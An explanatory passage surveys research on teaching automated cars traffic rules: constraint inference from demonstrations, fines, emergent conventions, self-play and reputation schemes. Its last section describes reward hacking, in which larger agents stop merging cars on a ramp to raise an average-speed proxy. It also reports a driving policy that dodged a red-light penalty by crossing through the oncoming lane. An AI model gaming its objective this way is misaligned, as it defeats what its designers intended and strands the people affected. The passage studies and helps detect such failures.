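The researchers also tried larger minimum distances of 40 and 60 metres. Drivers are commonly advised to stay two seconds behind the car ahead, which is 60 metres at highD's average speed of about 30 metres per second. At both distances, even an agent trained on the true limit drove badly, because it often left the road to keep its distance from other cars in the recorded traffic. The benchmark therefore uses 20 metres, which an agent could keep but which is only two-thirds of a second at that speed.

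### How well the methods recovered the limits

Liu and colleagues compared four methods, each of which saw the demonstrations but not the limit:

- GACL trains a classifier to tell expert driving from the agent's own and subtracts a penalty from the reward for actions that look unlike the experts'.
- BC2L trains a similar classifier but treats its output as a constraint.
- MECL is the neural-network version of Scobee and Sastry's maximum-likelihood method.
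- VICRL, their own proposal, estimates a range of plausible answers to how permissible each action is, instead of a single value.

The table gives the share of test drives in which the agent broke the true limit and the average reward it collected without breaking that limit.

| Method | Speed limit: violations | Speed limit: reward | Distance: violations | Distance: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
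| GACL | 14% | −19.1 | 19% | −17.0 |
| BC2L | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| MECL | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

GACL had the fewest violations. It also had by far the worst rewards, because its car left the road much more often than the others. A car that leaves the road early has little chance to speed or tailgate, which may explain part of GACL's low violation rate. Of the other three methods, VICRL broke the limits least often. Rewards for those three varied so much between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 12 points, that the differences between them mean little. On the speed task, VICRL's reward was statistically indistinguishable from those of BC2L and MECL.

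These results are poor given such favourable conditions. The demonstrations contained no violations, the methods were given the reward, and each rule was a single numerical limit. VICRL still broke the speed limit in about a quarter of its drives and the distance limit in almost a third. The methods also failed to prevent collisions, especially in the distance task. When Liu and colleagues imposed both limits at once, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell considerably.

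As in the Ghent experiments, an agent could behave well even when the inferred rule was wrong. On small grids, where Liu and colleagues could map the inferred bans, most methods produced an agent that moved much like the expert, but the bans clearly differed from the true ones and usually covered too much.

### A budget for violations

A strict minimum gap has an obvious problem on a real motorway. When another car cuts in, the driver behind is suddenly too close without having done anything wrong. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, point out that where chance plays a part, an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero. They therefore infer soft constraints, which an agent has to satisfy only on average. The agent looks for the policy that solves this problem:

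maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ β

Here r is the reward and c is the cost of taking action a in state s at time t. γ (gamma) is the discount factor, Σ sums over the steps of a trip, and E is the average over many trips. The budget β (beta) is the highest average cost the agent may incur.

Suppose each second spent too close to the car ahead counts as 1 toward a budget of 3, with no discounting. Anna follows too closely for three seconds on every trip. Ben keeps his distance on nine trips and tailgates for 30 seconds on the tenth. Both average 3 per trip, so both satisfy the soft constraint. Only Ben would break a rule against exceeding three seconds on any single trip, but both would break a complete ban on following too closely.

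For safety, Ben's half-minute may matter more than all of Anna's brief lapses, but they count equally in the average. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that future work could instead require the cost to stay within the budget with a given probability. If that probability were 95 per cent, Anna would pass and Ben would fail, because only 90 per cent of his trips stay within the budget.

A budget also differs from the exceptions in a defeasible norm. Under such a norm, a driver who is too close because another car cut in has an excuse, but one who tailgates to bully someone out of the lane does not. If only speed and distance count against the budget, both drivers use it up at the same rate.

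Gaurav and colleagues' method alternates between two steps. It first trains an agent to maximise reward while staying within the budget under the current cost function. It then adjusts the cost function to raise the cost of what its agents have done so far, while keeping the experts' average cost within the budget, so behaviour that the agents show and the experts avoid gets a higher cost. In theory, repeating these steps leads to a policy that drives like the experts. The practical version simplifies the second step and loses that guarantee, but it still converged in the experiments.

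The researchers fix the budget in advance and learn only the costs. This is mathematically harmless, because doubling both the costs and the budget gives the same constraint. But it means the budget is not an estimate of how much tailgating drivers consider acceptable.

### Three to four seconds behind the car ahead

Gaurav and colleagues also used highD, but with the human drivers as the experts. They learned a cost function from about 100 recorded trajectories in one scenario. The cost depended on the car's speed and its centre-to-centre distance from the car ahead. The agent controlled only its acceleration.

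The inferred distance increased with speed. At 20 metres per second, the paper's method and two comparison methods all required roughly 60 to 80 metres, or three to four seconds of travel. Near 40 metres per second, the paper's method required 125 to 150 metres, which is still three to four seconds, while the other two required 160 to 180. The comparison methods also heavily penalised some very large gaps, which makes no sense as a safety rule.

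The inferred gap is much longer than the 20 metres in the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, and also longer than the two-second recommendation. This does not show that German drivers are unusually careful. Drivers sometimes got closer, since some of the recorded driving fell inside the area that each method penalised. Light traffic could also produce long gaps without anyone trying to keep them. To distinguish caution from light traffic, researchers would need situations in which drivers could have gained by closing up but chose not to.

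The true constraint is unknown, so nobody could score the result against it. Gaurav and colleagues instead checked whether each method assigned low costs to the situations in the recordings, "since they are acceptable states". That is a reasonable test of whether a method describes the drivers, but it assumes they drove acceptably.

The second motorway experiment used about 1,000 recorded lane changes from a related dataset, exiD, with no other vehicles nearby. The learned constraint discouraged sideways movement away from the target lane, but less strongly when the vehicle was close to it. The two comparison methods failed to find a satisfactory constraint. The learned constraint mostly describes what changing lanes means, so it is hardly a traffic norm, and a more detailed reward could have expressed it just as well.

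### Lane changes with a rule added by hand

In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020) learned the reward from demonstrations but wrote the constraints themselves. A car can then copy a driver's style without copying the driver's violations.

Much as Scobee and Sastry did for whole paths, they assume that the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its long-term value, Q. So for any two actions a and b in the same state

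Q(a) − Q(b) = log P(a) − log P(b)

If a demonstrator keeps its lane 80 per cent of the time in some situation and moves left 20 per cent of the time, keeping the lane is worth log 4, or about 1.39, more than moving left. The program works backwards from such differences to a reward. It then excludes forbidden actions, both when it chooses a move and when it estimates the value of later moves, so that the car's planning accounts for the rule.

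The researchers tested this in SUMO on a three-lane motorway 1,000 metres long. The demonstrator was again an agent, trained without a keep-right rule. The learner had to copy the demonstrator's style while obeying a simplified German rule that cars must keep right whenever they have a gap of at least 20 seconds, which is 400 metres at the agent's desired speed of 20 metres per second. Kalweit and colleagues compare the task to taking a driving style from American to German motorways. The agent decided only whether to stay in its lane or move left or right, while other controllers handled acceleration and collision avoidance.

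With 50,000 samples from the demonstrator, the learner drove only slightly slower than the demonstrator and never broke the rule in 260 test scenarios with 30 to 90 vehicles, across five training runs. Kalweit and colleagues also report competent driving after only 1,000 samples, equivalent to about half an hour of demonstrations, but they judged that result by average speed. At that rate, 50,000 samples are equivalent to about 25 hours.

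The half-hour result is good evidence that the method learns a driving style from little data. The absence of violations is weaker evidence of learning, because the program, like the Ghent method, removes forbidden moves from the agent's options. But the car still made good progress under the rule.

### What drivers do and what they ought to do

None of these three studies recovered a known norm from human driving. Liu and colleagues used programs rather than people to demonstrate the limits, Gaurav and colleagues had no true limit to compare with, and Kalweit and colleagues wrote the rule themselves. Norms are hard to infer from recordings because the way people drive doesn't establish how they ought to drive.

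The budget method can assign a low cost to dangerous behaviour because it is common. It has to keep the experts' average cost within the budget, so the more often drivers do something, the less it can cost. With a budget of 3, each second of tailgating can cost up to 1 if drivers tailgate for three seconds per trip, but only up to 0.1 if they tailgate for 30 seconds, even though tailgating is just as dangerous.

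More data would not correct this, because speeding drivers all err in the same direction, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out over many recordings. Liu and colleagues tested imperfect demonstrations, but only in simulated robot tasks, where they made the expert take random actions until 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the recordings contained a violation. The learners committed more violations as that share rose. MECL performed best, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80 per cent. Human speeding is probably harder to handle than random errors, because it follows a pattern and shortens the trip, so it looks like sensible behaviour under a higher limit.

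Inference can also produce rules that are too strict. Suppose the researchers' reward favours speed, but a driver stays at 110 kilometres per hour to save fuel. The program can attribute the lost reward only to a constraint, so it may infer a speed limit of 110. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, when demonstrations are imperfect, their method will similarly find constraints that make the demonstrations look optimal. Researchers could avoid guessing what drivers want by learning the reward and the constraints together, but many combinations of the two explain the same drives equally well.

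There is still a good case for learning from ordinary drivers. Many expectations on the road, such as how large a gap to leave when merging or when to let someone in, exist only because people share them. No statute specifies them, so common practice is the best evidence available. A car that ignored them could surprise the people around it. Liu and colleagues cite keeping further away from lorries and slowing down on crowded roads, and they hope that learning such habits will make automated driving more natural. But where many drivers break the legal speed limit, a limit inferred from their driving would permit speeding.

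Disagreement between drivers has received less attention. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lists 18 methods in its overview, 14 of which assume that a single agent produced the demonstrations. One of the exceptions, by Qiao and colleagues (2023), sorts unlabelled recordings by type of driver and infers separate constraints for each type. This could distinguish lorries from sports cars, or cautious drivers from reckless ones. Someone would still have to decide which group the automated car should imitate.

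Another method in the survey, from Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), adds some of the missing judgement by giving the program pairs of demonstrations with one marked as better. The program infers constraints that explain the ranking. A reviewer could rank a drive with a 60-metre gap above an otherwise identical one with a 20-metre gap, even if most drivers leave only 20. The program could then learn that the common behaviour is worse, provided the reviewer doesn't also consider 20 metres enough.

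## Rules imposed by fines and rules that emerge without them

An agent can also learn a rule without watching anyone follow it. A traffic authority can announce the rule and fine drivers who break it, or drivers can settle on one among themselves because each does better when the others are predictable. Researchers have tried both in simulated traffic.

### A controller that fines drivers

TrafficMAS is an extension of SUMO in which each simulated driver decides whether to obey norms. The master's thesis behind it, *Norm-based distributed controllers in a Multi-Agent System*, assumes that automated vehicles will have their own goals, which may conflict with those of the traffic system's designers. The designers cannot steer the vehicles directly, but they can issue norms and fine vehicles that ignore them.

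A TrafficMAS controller reads road sensors, works out what each vehicle should do and issues an obligation. If later readings show that the vehicle did not comply, the controller sanctions it. The user chooses which norms apply, which sensors each controller can read, which other controllers it exchanges information with, and the mix of driver types.

One of the norms governs a merge, where two streams of traffic meet on a main road. The controller uses readings from both streams to list all the vehicles in the order they would reach the merge point if they carried on as they were. It also tracks when the merge point will next be free. For each vehicle, it calculates the speed needed to arrive a safety margin after that time, or later if the vehicle can't physically get there by then.

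Suppose a car is in the right-hand lane of the main road, 150 metres from a merge point that will be free in nine seconds. The controller adds a one-second margin and obliges the car to drive at 15 metres per second and pass the merge point in the right-hand lane. If the merge point were busy for another 19 seconds, the required speed would be 7.5 metres per second. When the required speed is below a preset threshold, say 10 metres per second, the controller obliges the car to move to the left-hand lane and leave the space to the merging traffic. A car that passes the merge point in the wrong lane gets a sanction, and a car in the correct lane can also get one if it did not reach its assigned speed.

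The experiments in the thesis demonstrate the software's features. Whether a fine would change a driver's decision depends on the driver's incentives, which are simple enough to write down.

### When a fine deters

A driver who cares only about costs and benefits will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the authority detects a violation, F is the fine and G is what the driver gains by violating. Take a driver who saves 21 seconds by running a red light and values each second at one point:

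| Fine | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 30 | Stop |
| 30 | 50% | 15 | Run the light |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | Stop |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | Run the light |
| 300 | 10% | 30 | Stop |

The gain from breaking a rule varies, so a fixed fine deters only some violations. An expected fine of 30 deters a driver who would save 21 seconds but not one who would save 40.

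For a program that learns by trial and error, a large fine that is rarely imposed works much worse than a small one that is certain, even though in theory the two work equally well. With a fine of 3,000 and a 1 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is again 30, but the agent will run the light 100 times on average before it first pays, and until then it learns as if there were no fine.

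Detection of violations is usually certain in simulated training, but TrafficMAS is closer to a real road because its controllers rely entirely on sensors. A driver who learned where the sensors were could behave well only at those points.

### Forty drivers with and without fines

In *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) trained drivers whose violations were always detected and fined. The road network had 12 one-way sections, each 100 units long with one or two lanes, and nine intersections, including a crossroads in the middle. It had no traffic lights or right-of-way rules. Forty cars, all using the same policy, drove around it for 500 steps of 0.2 seconds. Each driver could see 50 units ahead, and in each step it could accelerate, brake or hold its speed, and could also change lanes.

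The researchers defined three rules. A car must not exceed a speed of 10, a fifth of its maximum, in an intersection or within two car lengths of one. It must leave enough room to stop behind the car ahead, and it must not stay in the left lane when it can see no car ahead in the right lane.

In each step, a driver earned its speed divided by the maximum speed, which gave a reward between 0 and 1. With fines switched on, it also lost 1 point for every rule it was breaking, so it could not come out ahead in any step where it broke a rule. A driver at full speed who broke one rule earned nothing, the same as a parked car. Crashing carried no penalty of its own, but the cars involved stopped moving, earned nothing more, and blocked the road for others.

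Over 20 repetitions, the drivers trained with fines were slower, drove at more similar speeds, and had fewer collisions. The drivers trained without fines were faster, although repeatedly running into the wreckage of earlier crashes slowed them down. When Talamini and colleagues varied the traffic from 10 to 80 cars, collisions among the unfined drivers kept rising with the number of cars. Collisions among the fined drivers stayed much lower, but the total distance they travelled stopped growing beyond a certain number of cars. The rules had produced congestion, which Talamini and colleagues believe kept the traffic safe.

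Some of the slowdown may be a side effect of how the distance rule works. When no car is in view, the program records the gap ahead as 50, the limit of the driver's vision, and the rule subtracts a car length of 7, leaving 43 units for stopping. The cars brake at 2 units per second squared, so they need more room than that at any speed above about 13, roughly a quarter of the maximum. If the researchers applied the formula to empty roads as well, drivers were fined for exceeding that speed whether or not a car was ahead, and the experiment was partly a test of a low speed limit.

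Talamini and colleagues prefer fines to a system that replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones, because a driver trained under such a system never becomes aware of the rules and could behave unpredictably once it is removed. They also found that the drivers remained safer after training, when nobody was fining them, but this is only limited reassurance because a policy that has stopped learning cannot react to the end of the fines. If the drivers had kept training without fines, the reward for speed would have given them a reason to abandon the rules.

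### Rules that nobody put in the reward

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, left road rules out of the reward. In their two-dimensional simulator, an agent earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. Smaller deductions for jerky driving and remaining distance encouraged it to drive smoothly and arrive soon. All the agents used one neural network, which the researchers trained to maximise the sum of the agents' rewards. This makes cooperation easier to learn than if each agent maximised only its own reward.

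The agents perceived their surroundings through a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object in many directions, here up to 50 metres. To make perception unreliable, the researchers deleted a random share of the readings in every step. Pal and colleagues looked for seven behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying traffic signals | Which signal cars had seen when they entered a junction | Fewer violations with more cars and noisier sensors |
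| Keeping to lanes | Distance from the middle of the road | Eight cars formed two lanes, both on the right |
| Right of way | Whether the first car to reach a junction was also the first to leave | Yes in 85% of cases |
| Signalling | How closely a one-bit message matched the sender's heading | Closer match with noisier sensors |
| Fast lanes | Positions of fast and slow cars on a one-way road | Fast cars gathered on the right |
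| Safe distance | Whether a car had room to slow to the speed of the one ahead | Yes in 98.45% of cases |
| Care near pedestrians | Distance from pedestrians, compared with stopping distance | Most cars stayed over 6 metres away and could have stopped |

Traffic density and poor perception matter because they determine whether a signal is worth obeying. A car alone at a junction only loses time by waiting, and the single agent that Pal and colleagues trained had no need to follow the signal. With more cars around, ignoring the signal more often leads to a crash. A car with perfect sensors can still watch the cross traffic and cross in a gap, but when its sensors miss a quarter or half of what is there, the signal provides information that it can't reliably get for itself. Lanes became more distinct for the same reason, since a driver who can't clearly see oncoming cars benefits from knowing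 where they will be. Too much noise spoiled the effect, however, because the agents learned poorly at 75 per cent.

Agents in this experiment received one of three numbers as a signal, not a colour. Nothing in training tied any particular number to stopping, but the agents learned to use the signal to take turns, which is the purpose of a traffic light. After training, the researchers watched the cars to work out which number had come to mean "stop", then coloured their graphs to match.

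The safe-distance result depends on a lenient definition. Pal and colleagues assume that the car ahead keeps its speed, so the distance a follower needs depends only on how much faster it is travelling. Two cars both travelling at 30 metres per second therefore count as safe with one metre between them. The Krauss model in SUMO, which allows for the leader braking, would require about 30 metres with a headway of one second. By the lenient definition, human drivers in nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city traffic, kept a safe distance 99.56 per cent of the time. The agents violated it about three and a half times as often as people did.

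In several of the experiments, including those on signals and right of way, the cars also followed fixed paths and controlled only their acceleration. They could not swerve, so braking was the obvious way to avoid a collision.

### Driving for 1.6 billion kilometres

In self-play, an agent trains among copies of itself, so the traffic around it improves as it does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Apple that took this method much further with a simulator called Gigaflow. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users on a variant of one of eight maps. A single network with six million parameters controlled all the road users,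 including lorries, bicycles and pedestrians.

Without any recordings of human driving, the network learned to merge in turn, negotiate crowded roundabouts, and turn around in several moves when an accident blocked the road. No reward term described these manoeuvres. However, the reward did penalise running red lights and stop signs, and it encouraged staying centred in the lane and aligned with it. In this experiment, skill in traffic emerged from self-play, but the designers imposed the rule of stopping at red through a penalty.

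The size of the fine varied between agents because each agent received its own randomly chosen reward weights. It could see those weights but not the other agents'. As a result, some agents drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Every agent had to learn to cope with all these kinds of driver. A user can change the weights after training, so the same network can drive lawfully or recklessly.

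Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three benchmarks and report that it beat the best specialised system on each. CARLA is a detailed driving simulator with routes of one to three kilometres, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes taken from real recordings. In Waymax, the policy was involved in 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers examined every collision and judged that the policy was at fault in five, which it could have avoided. In long simulated drives, it averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents, equivalent to 17.5 years of driving.

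These scores cover different rules. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan does not penalise it, so a high nuPlan score is not evidence that a car stops at red lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that running the light can even be an advantage, because nuPlan rewards progress and penalises hard braking.

### What emerged in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a partial reproduction of Gigaflow, shows more clearly which rules need a reward. The researchers trained two policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the system on a real vehicle. Their reward resembled Gigaflow's and included a penalty for crossing a red light, but no penalty for ignoring a stop line and no reward for giving way to pedestrians. The networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's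 and were trained on far less driving, with 57 years for the better one.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Better Tartu policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 96.35 |

All scores are out of 100. On the Waymax measure, which the Gigaflow researchers devised, the recorded human drives score no more than 99.07. The CARLA comparison somewhat favours Gigaflow, because Gigaflow was trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps.

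Sisask and colleagues then tested the better policy in scenes on the Tartu map. Before a turn, it moved into the correct lane in 127 of 128 cases. In 63 scenes, two cars approached a junction or roundabout, one of them from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road yielded. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one scene. The agents had learned to avoid each other at junctions with practically no use of the lines that legally determine who should yield.

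The car stopped for pedestrians waiting at a crossing in 39 per cent of cases. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent of cases, passed behind them in 71 per cent and cut in front in 15 per cent. Penalising collisions gives a policy an incentive to avoid hitting people, but not to wait for someone who is still on the pavement.

In CARLA, the same policy often drove past stop signs without stopping. The researchers reviewed 117 of these violations and found that in 62 per cent there was nobody to give way to. In another 24 per cent the car did give way, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14 per cent were dangerous. American law requires drivers to stop at a stop sign even when the junction is empty, but the Tartu policy had no way to learn this. Gigaflow's policy almost never ran stop signs. Its published description lists a penalty for doing so, although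 Sisask and colleagues find the paper's statements about this contradictory.

Even the explicit penalty for running red lights could be avoided. Of 110 red-light violations, most occurred because the two simulators differ in what counts as crossing on red, but in about 16 per cent the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane, where no penalty applied.

### Agents that understand only each other

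Agents trained only with copies of themselves may also develop habits that confuse other drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely could learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Training doesn't discourage this as long as all the other agents do the same. They count nine individually tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward, which its developers call minimalistic, and argue that adding terms until the driving looks right is laborious and fragile.

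Their alternative combines a simple reward, 1 point for arriving and minus 1 for colliding or leaving the road, with 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They first train a small network to imitate the recordings. During self-play, they then penalize the agent more the further its choice of actions departs from what the imitator would do in the same situation, so no one has to list the rules that human drivers follow.

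The researchers tested the trained agent among replayed human drivers in 10,000 scenes that were new to it. With pure self-play, collisions occurred in 2.1 per cent of scenes. With 30 minutes of human data, that fell to 0.7 per cent, while the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, so the share of trips completed without either failure hardly changed. Because the replayed drivers follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does, the test can show whether the agent fits in with human habits, but not whether it would confuse a person and make them react badly.

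*SPACeR* (2025) has the same aim but derives its human-like reward from a large model of human driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) warns that self-play often fits an agent to its own behaviour. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) moves self-play from city streets to motorways, where small steering errors have larger consequences.

### A reputation that takes time to recover

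*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines written rules with learned ones and replaces the fine with a loss of reputation. The written rules cover law and safety and are mandatory. If the agent chooses a forbidden action, the system carries out the nearest permitted one. The learned rules are social norms drawn from data, such as how sharply to accelerate, and the agent can break them.

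An agent's reputation w lies between 0 and 1. After each action, the system measures how far the action was from what each set of norms allows and converts the larger departure into a score δ (delta), which is 1 for full compliance and 0 for a departure beyond a set tolerance. The new reputation is

w_new = min(w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001, δ)

A violation immediately lowers an agent's reputation to δ. Good behaviour raises it again, slowly at first and then faster, at a rate set by α. An agent whose reputation has dropped to zero needs four good actions to restore it when α is 10, and 45 when α is 0.1. The system multiplies every positive reward by the reputation, so an agent with a low reputation can still reach its goal but gets little reward for it. The system also makes negative rewards up to twice as bad.

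Varys and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid, where reaching the goal earns 100 points, each step subtracts 1, and a social norm forbids walking on the lawn. The table gives the discounted total for three routes.

| Good actions needed to recover | Worst offence against the lawn rule | Lesser offence | Around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
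| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The deterrence inequality applies here too, with the lost reward as the fine. Keeping off the lawn becomes the best choice only when recovery takes nine steps. One advantage over an ordinary fine is that the loss grows with the gain from breaking the rule. If the designers doubled all the rewards, a fixed fine might no longer deter the agent, but the ranking of the three routes would stay the same. A drawback is that the loss depends on timing. An agent that crosses the lawn early and regains its reputation before reaching the goal still collects the full 100 points, while one that crosses just before the goal loses nearly all of them.

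In the main test, run in SUMO, a car had to cross a junction where traffic from the north had priority, and its reward favoured speed. The written rules were a limit of 50 kilometres per hour and SUMO's safety checks. For the social norms, the researchers trained a network to predict the range of speeds that drivers use. The comparison drivers crossed in 217 to 225 steps, or about 22 seconds. An agent with only the written rules crossed in 150 steps by accelerating hard enough to avoid waiting. An agent with only the learned norms, and with SUMO's checks switched off, took around 160 steps because it drove into the junction without giving way. An agent with both the written rules and the learned norms, and a recovery time of 45 actions, took about 225.

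Varys and colleagues describe this last policy as statistically indistinguishable from human driving. However, the "human" drivers were SUMO cars following the Krauss model with various top speeds and accelerations, so the agent learned to resemble a simulated driver. The researchers settled on a recovery time of 45 after shorter times produced cars that crossed too fast.

With SUMO's built-in checks, a car usually earns the same reward whether it chooses to stop or SUMO stops it. The system built by Varys and colleagues solves this problem by lowering the agent's reputation when it issues a forbidden command, even though SUMO never carries the command out. The agent therefore has a reason to stop issuing such commands. Testing the trained agent with the checks turned off would show whether it has learned not to issue them.

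### Conventions that work but break the law

An advantage of emergent rules over fines is that nobody needs to enforce them. In *Silk*, Mashayekhi, Du and colleagues simulated a junction where cars from different directions had to decide who goes first. In one version, a car gained 4 points for driving on while the cross traffic stopped, lost 5 if the cross traffic also drove on, and scored 0 for stopping. New cars inherited the experience of earlier cars that had travelled in the same direction. North–south cars ended up with priority in 502 of 1,000 runs and east–west cars in the other 498, depending on which group happened to drive on more often at the start.

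Once north–south traffic has priority, an east–west car that pushes in loses 5 points even without police. This also makes the convention hard to change. If the local law gives priority to east–west traffic instead, the authority has to make north–south cars stop, and each of them loses 4 points by stopping. The fine must therefore be more than 4 points if every offender is caught, and more than 8 if only half are. A much smaller fine might be enough before either habit has formed, because chance then decides which one does. Once north–south cars start to yield, east–west cars have their own reason to go, and the authority no longer needs to fine anyone.

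An agent that learns a convention in simulation cannot tell which convention the local law requires. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, the fast cars moved to the right. This keeps traffic flowing as well as a fast lane on the left does. It would suit Britain, where drivers overtake on the right, but it would be illegal on a German motorway. Which side of the road to drive on and what each signal colour means are conventions of the same kind. A fleet that learned to stop at green and go at red could run well by itself, but not alongside human drivers.

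A convention may also settle a conflict efficiently but unfairly. In another version of the *Silk* simulation, the payoffs favoured north–south traffic, and east–west cars learned to yield every time. In heavy traffic this could have kept them waiting a long time, so Mashayekhi and colleagues had the junction's manager temporarily hold back the north–south cars. The average journey took 24.65 time steps with this intervention and 25.70 without it.

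Fines can protect people whom a convention leaves out if someone can define the violation precisely enough to detect it. Sisask and colleagues propose a penalty for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, which is easy enough to program. They have not yet found a general method for determining whether a car gave way at a stop line, because cars slowing to yield and cars slowing to turn have much the same recorded speeds. Until somebody can tell the two apart, p in the inequality is close to zero for that rule, and they suggest learning the rule from human drivers instead.

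## A merging car that stops to raise average speed

A fine only deters behaviour that the designers thought of. If they overlook something, an agent can earn a high reward by driving in a way that nobody wanted and no rule in the program forbids. This can happen because designers often train an agent on a number that is easy to measure (the proxy reward) instead of the thing they care about (the true reward). Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward.

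Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, set out to produce and measure reward hacking. For each of several tasks, they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, trained agents on the proxies, and scored the agents on the true reward. In one task, a car learned to stop on a motorway ramp and never join the traffic.

### The merge

The researchers built the task in Flow, an extension of SUMO for training agents that control some of the vehicles in traffic. Researchers who had used Flow later ran a trial on a real highway. In the merge task, a ramp joins a straight stretch of highway. The Intelligent Driver Model controls most of the cars, so they slow down as they close in on the car ahead.

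The agent controls the remaining cars, which represent automated vehicles. For each one, it observes the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. It then sets the car's acceleration to any value within a continuous range. Its observations do not include how long any journey has taken.

The true reward favoured short commutes and little acceleration. In the proxy, Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with the cars' average velocity, since faster traffic normally means shorter commutes. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The motorway traffic no longer had to brake for merging cars, so average velocity rose, but the people on the ramp were stuck.

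### Why stopping pays

Suppose there are 22 cars, two of them on the ramp. If the two merge and everyone travels at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If the two stand still and the other 20 travel at 25, the average is 500/22, or about 22.7, so an agent rewarded for average speed gets a higher reward by stopping.

Unlike average speed, the average commute time eventually gets worse when cars stop. If each car has one kilometre to cover, the average commute is 50 seconds when every car merges. When two cars stop, the other 20 take only 40 seconds each, but the stopped cars' times keep growing. Once those two have waited 150 seconds, the average over all 22 cars passes 50 seconds, and after ten minutes it is 91. The designers would have to include unfinished journeys in the average, because the stopped cars never complete theirs and an average over completed trips would fall to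 40 seconds.

Stopping raises the average speed only because so few of the cars are on the ramp. With two of 22 cars stopped, the others need to go just over 10 per cent faster for that to happen. If 11 of the 22 were on the ramp, the others would have to more than double their speed.

The stopped car also passes every check in SUMO's default speed mode and hits no other vehicle, although stopping on a motorway ramp without good reason is illegal in many countries.

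The designers could add a penalty for standing still, but the agent could then crawl. At 1 metre per second, the two cars would take five minutes to cover a 300-metre ramp, and the average velocity meanwhile would be 22.8. A minimum speed would prevent this but would also penalise a car that has to wait for a gap in heavy traffic. The designers need a rule closer to "do not hold up the cars behind you without good reason", which allows exceptions and is much harder to program.

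### Four flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues tried four traffic proxies, including average velocity. They sort errors in proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives one too much or too little weight. A proxy with an ontological error measures the wrong quantity, such as velocity instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push congestion onto side streets.

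| Proxy | Type of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sharp change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average velocity instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Velocity measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows that a flawed reward does not always cause reward hacking. An agent penalised too little for acceleration can drive more jerkily than the designers would like, but in this experiment larger networks trained under this reward did not earn a lower true reward.

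The last column describes what happened as the networks grew. Across their tasks, the researchers varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With three of the traffic proxies, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size, and the agent's behaviour changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

One plausible reason for the abrupt change in the merge task is that merging slowly doesn't raise the average speed. A car that creeps up the ramp and then merges slowly lowers the average with its own speed and still makes others brake. A network would therefore have to learn not to merge at all before it gained anything.

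A developer who tested a series of small networks would see cars that merge, and could not predict from the trend that a larger network would make the car stop. This is a good argument against relying on extrapolation, but the researchers acknowledge that network size is only a rough measure of an agent's ability. They therefore also tested the traffic agent by keeping the network the same and rounding its accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

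### Detecting the stopped car

Designers who could measure the true reward would notice the drop. Pan and colleagues asked whether a program could flag a bad policy without that measurement. Their detectors start from a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily very good. For the velocity proxy, the trusted policy was a network with four hidden units.

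The detector lets the unknown policy drive. Every ten steps, it measures how much the unknown and trusted policies differ in the probabilities they assign to each possible action in the current situation. The score is either the average or the range of these differences over the drive. A high score means that the trusted policy would have driven differently.

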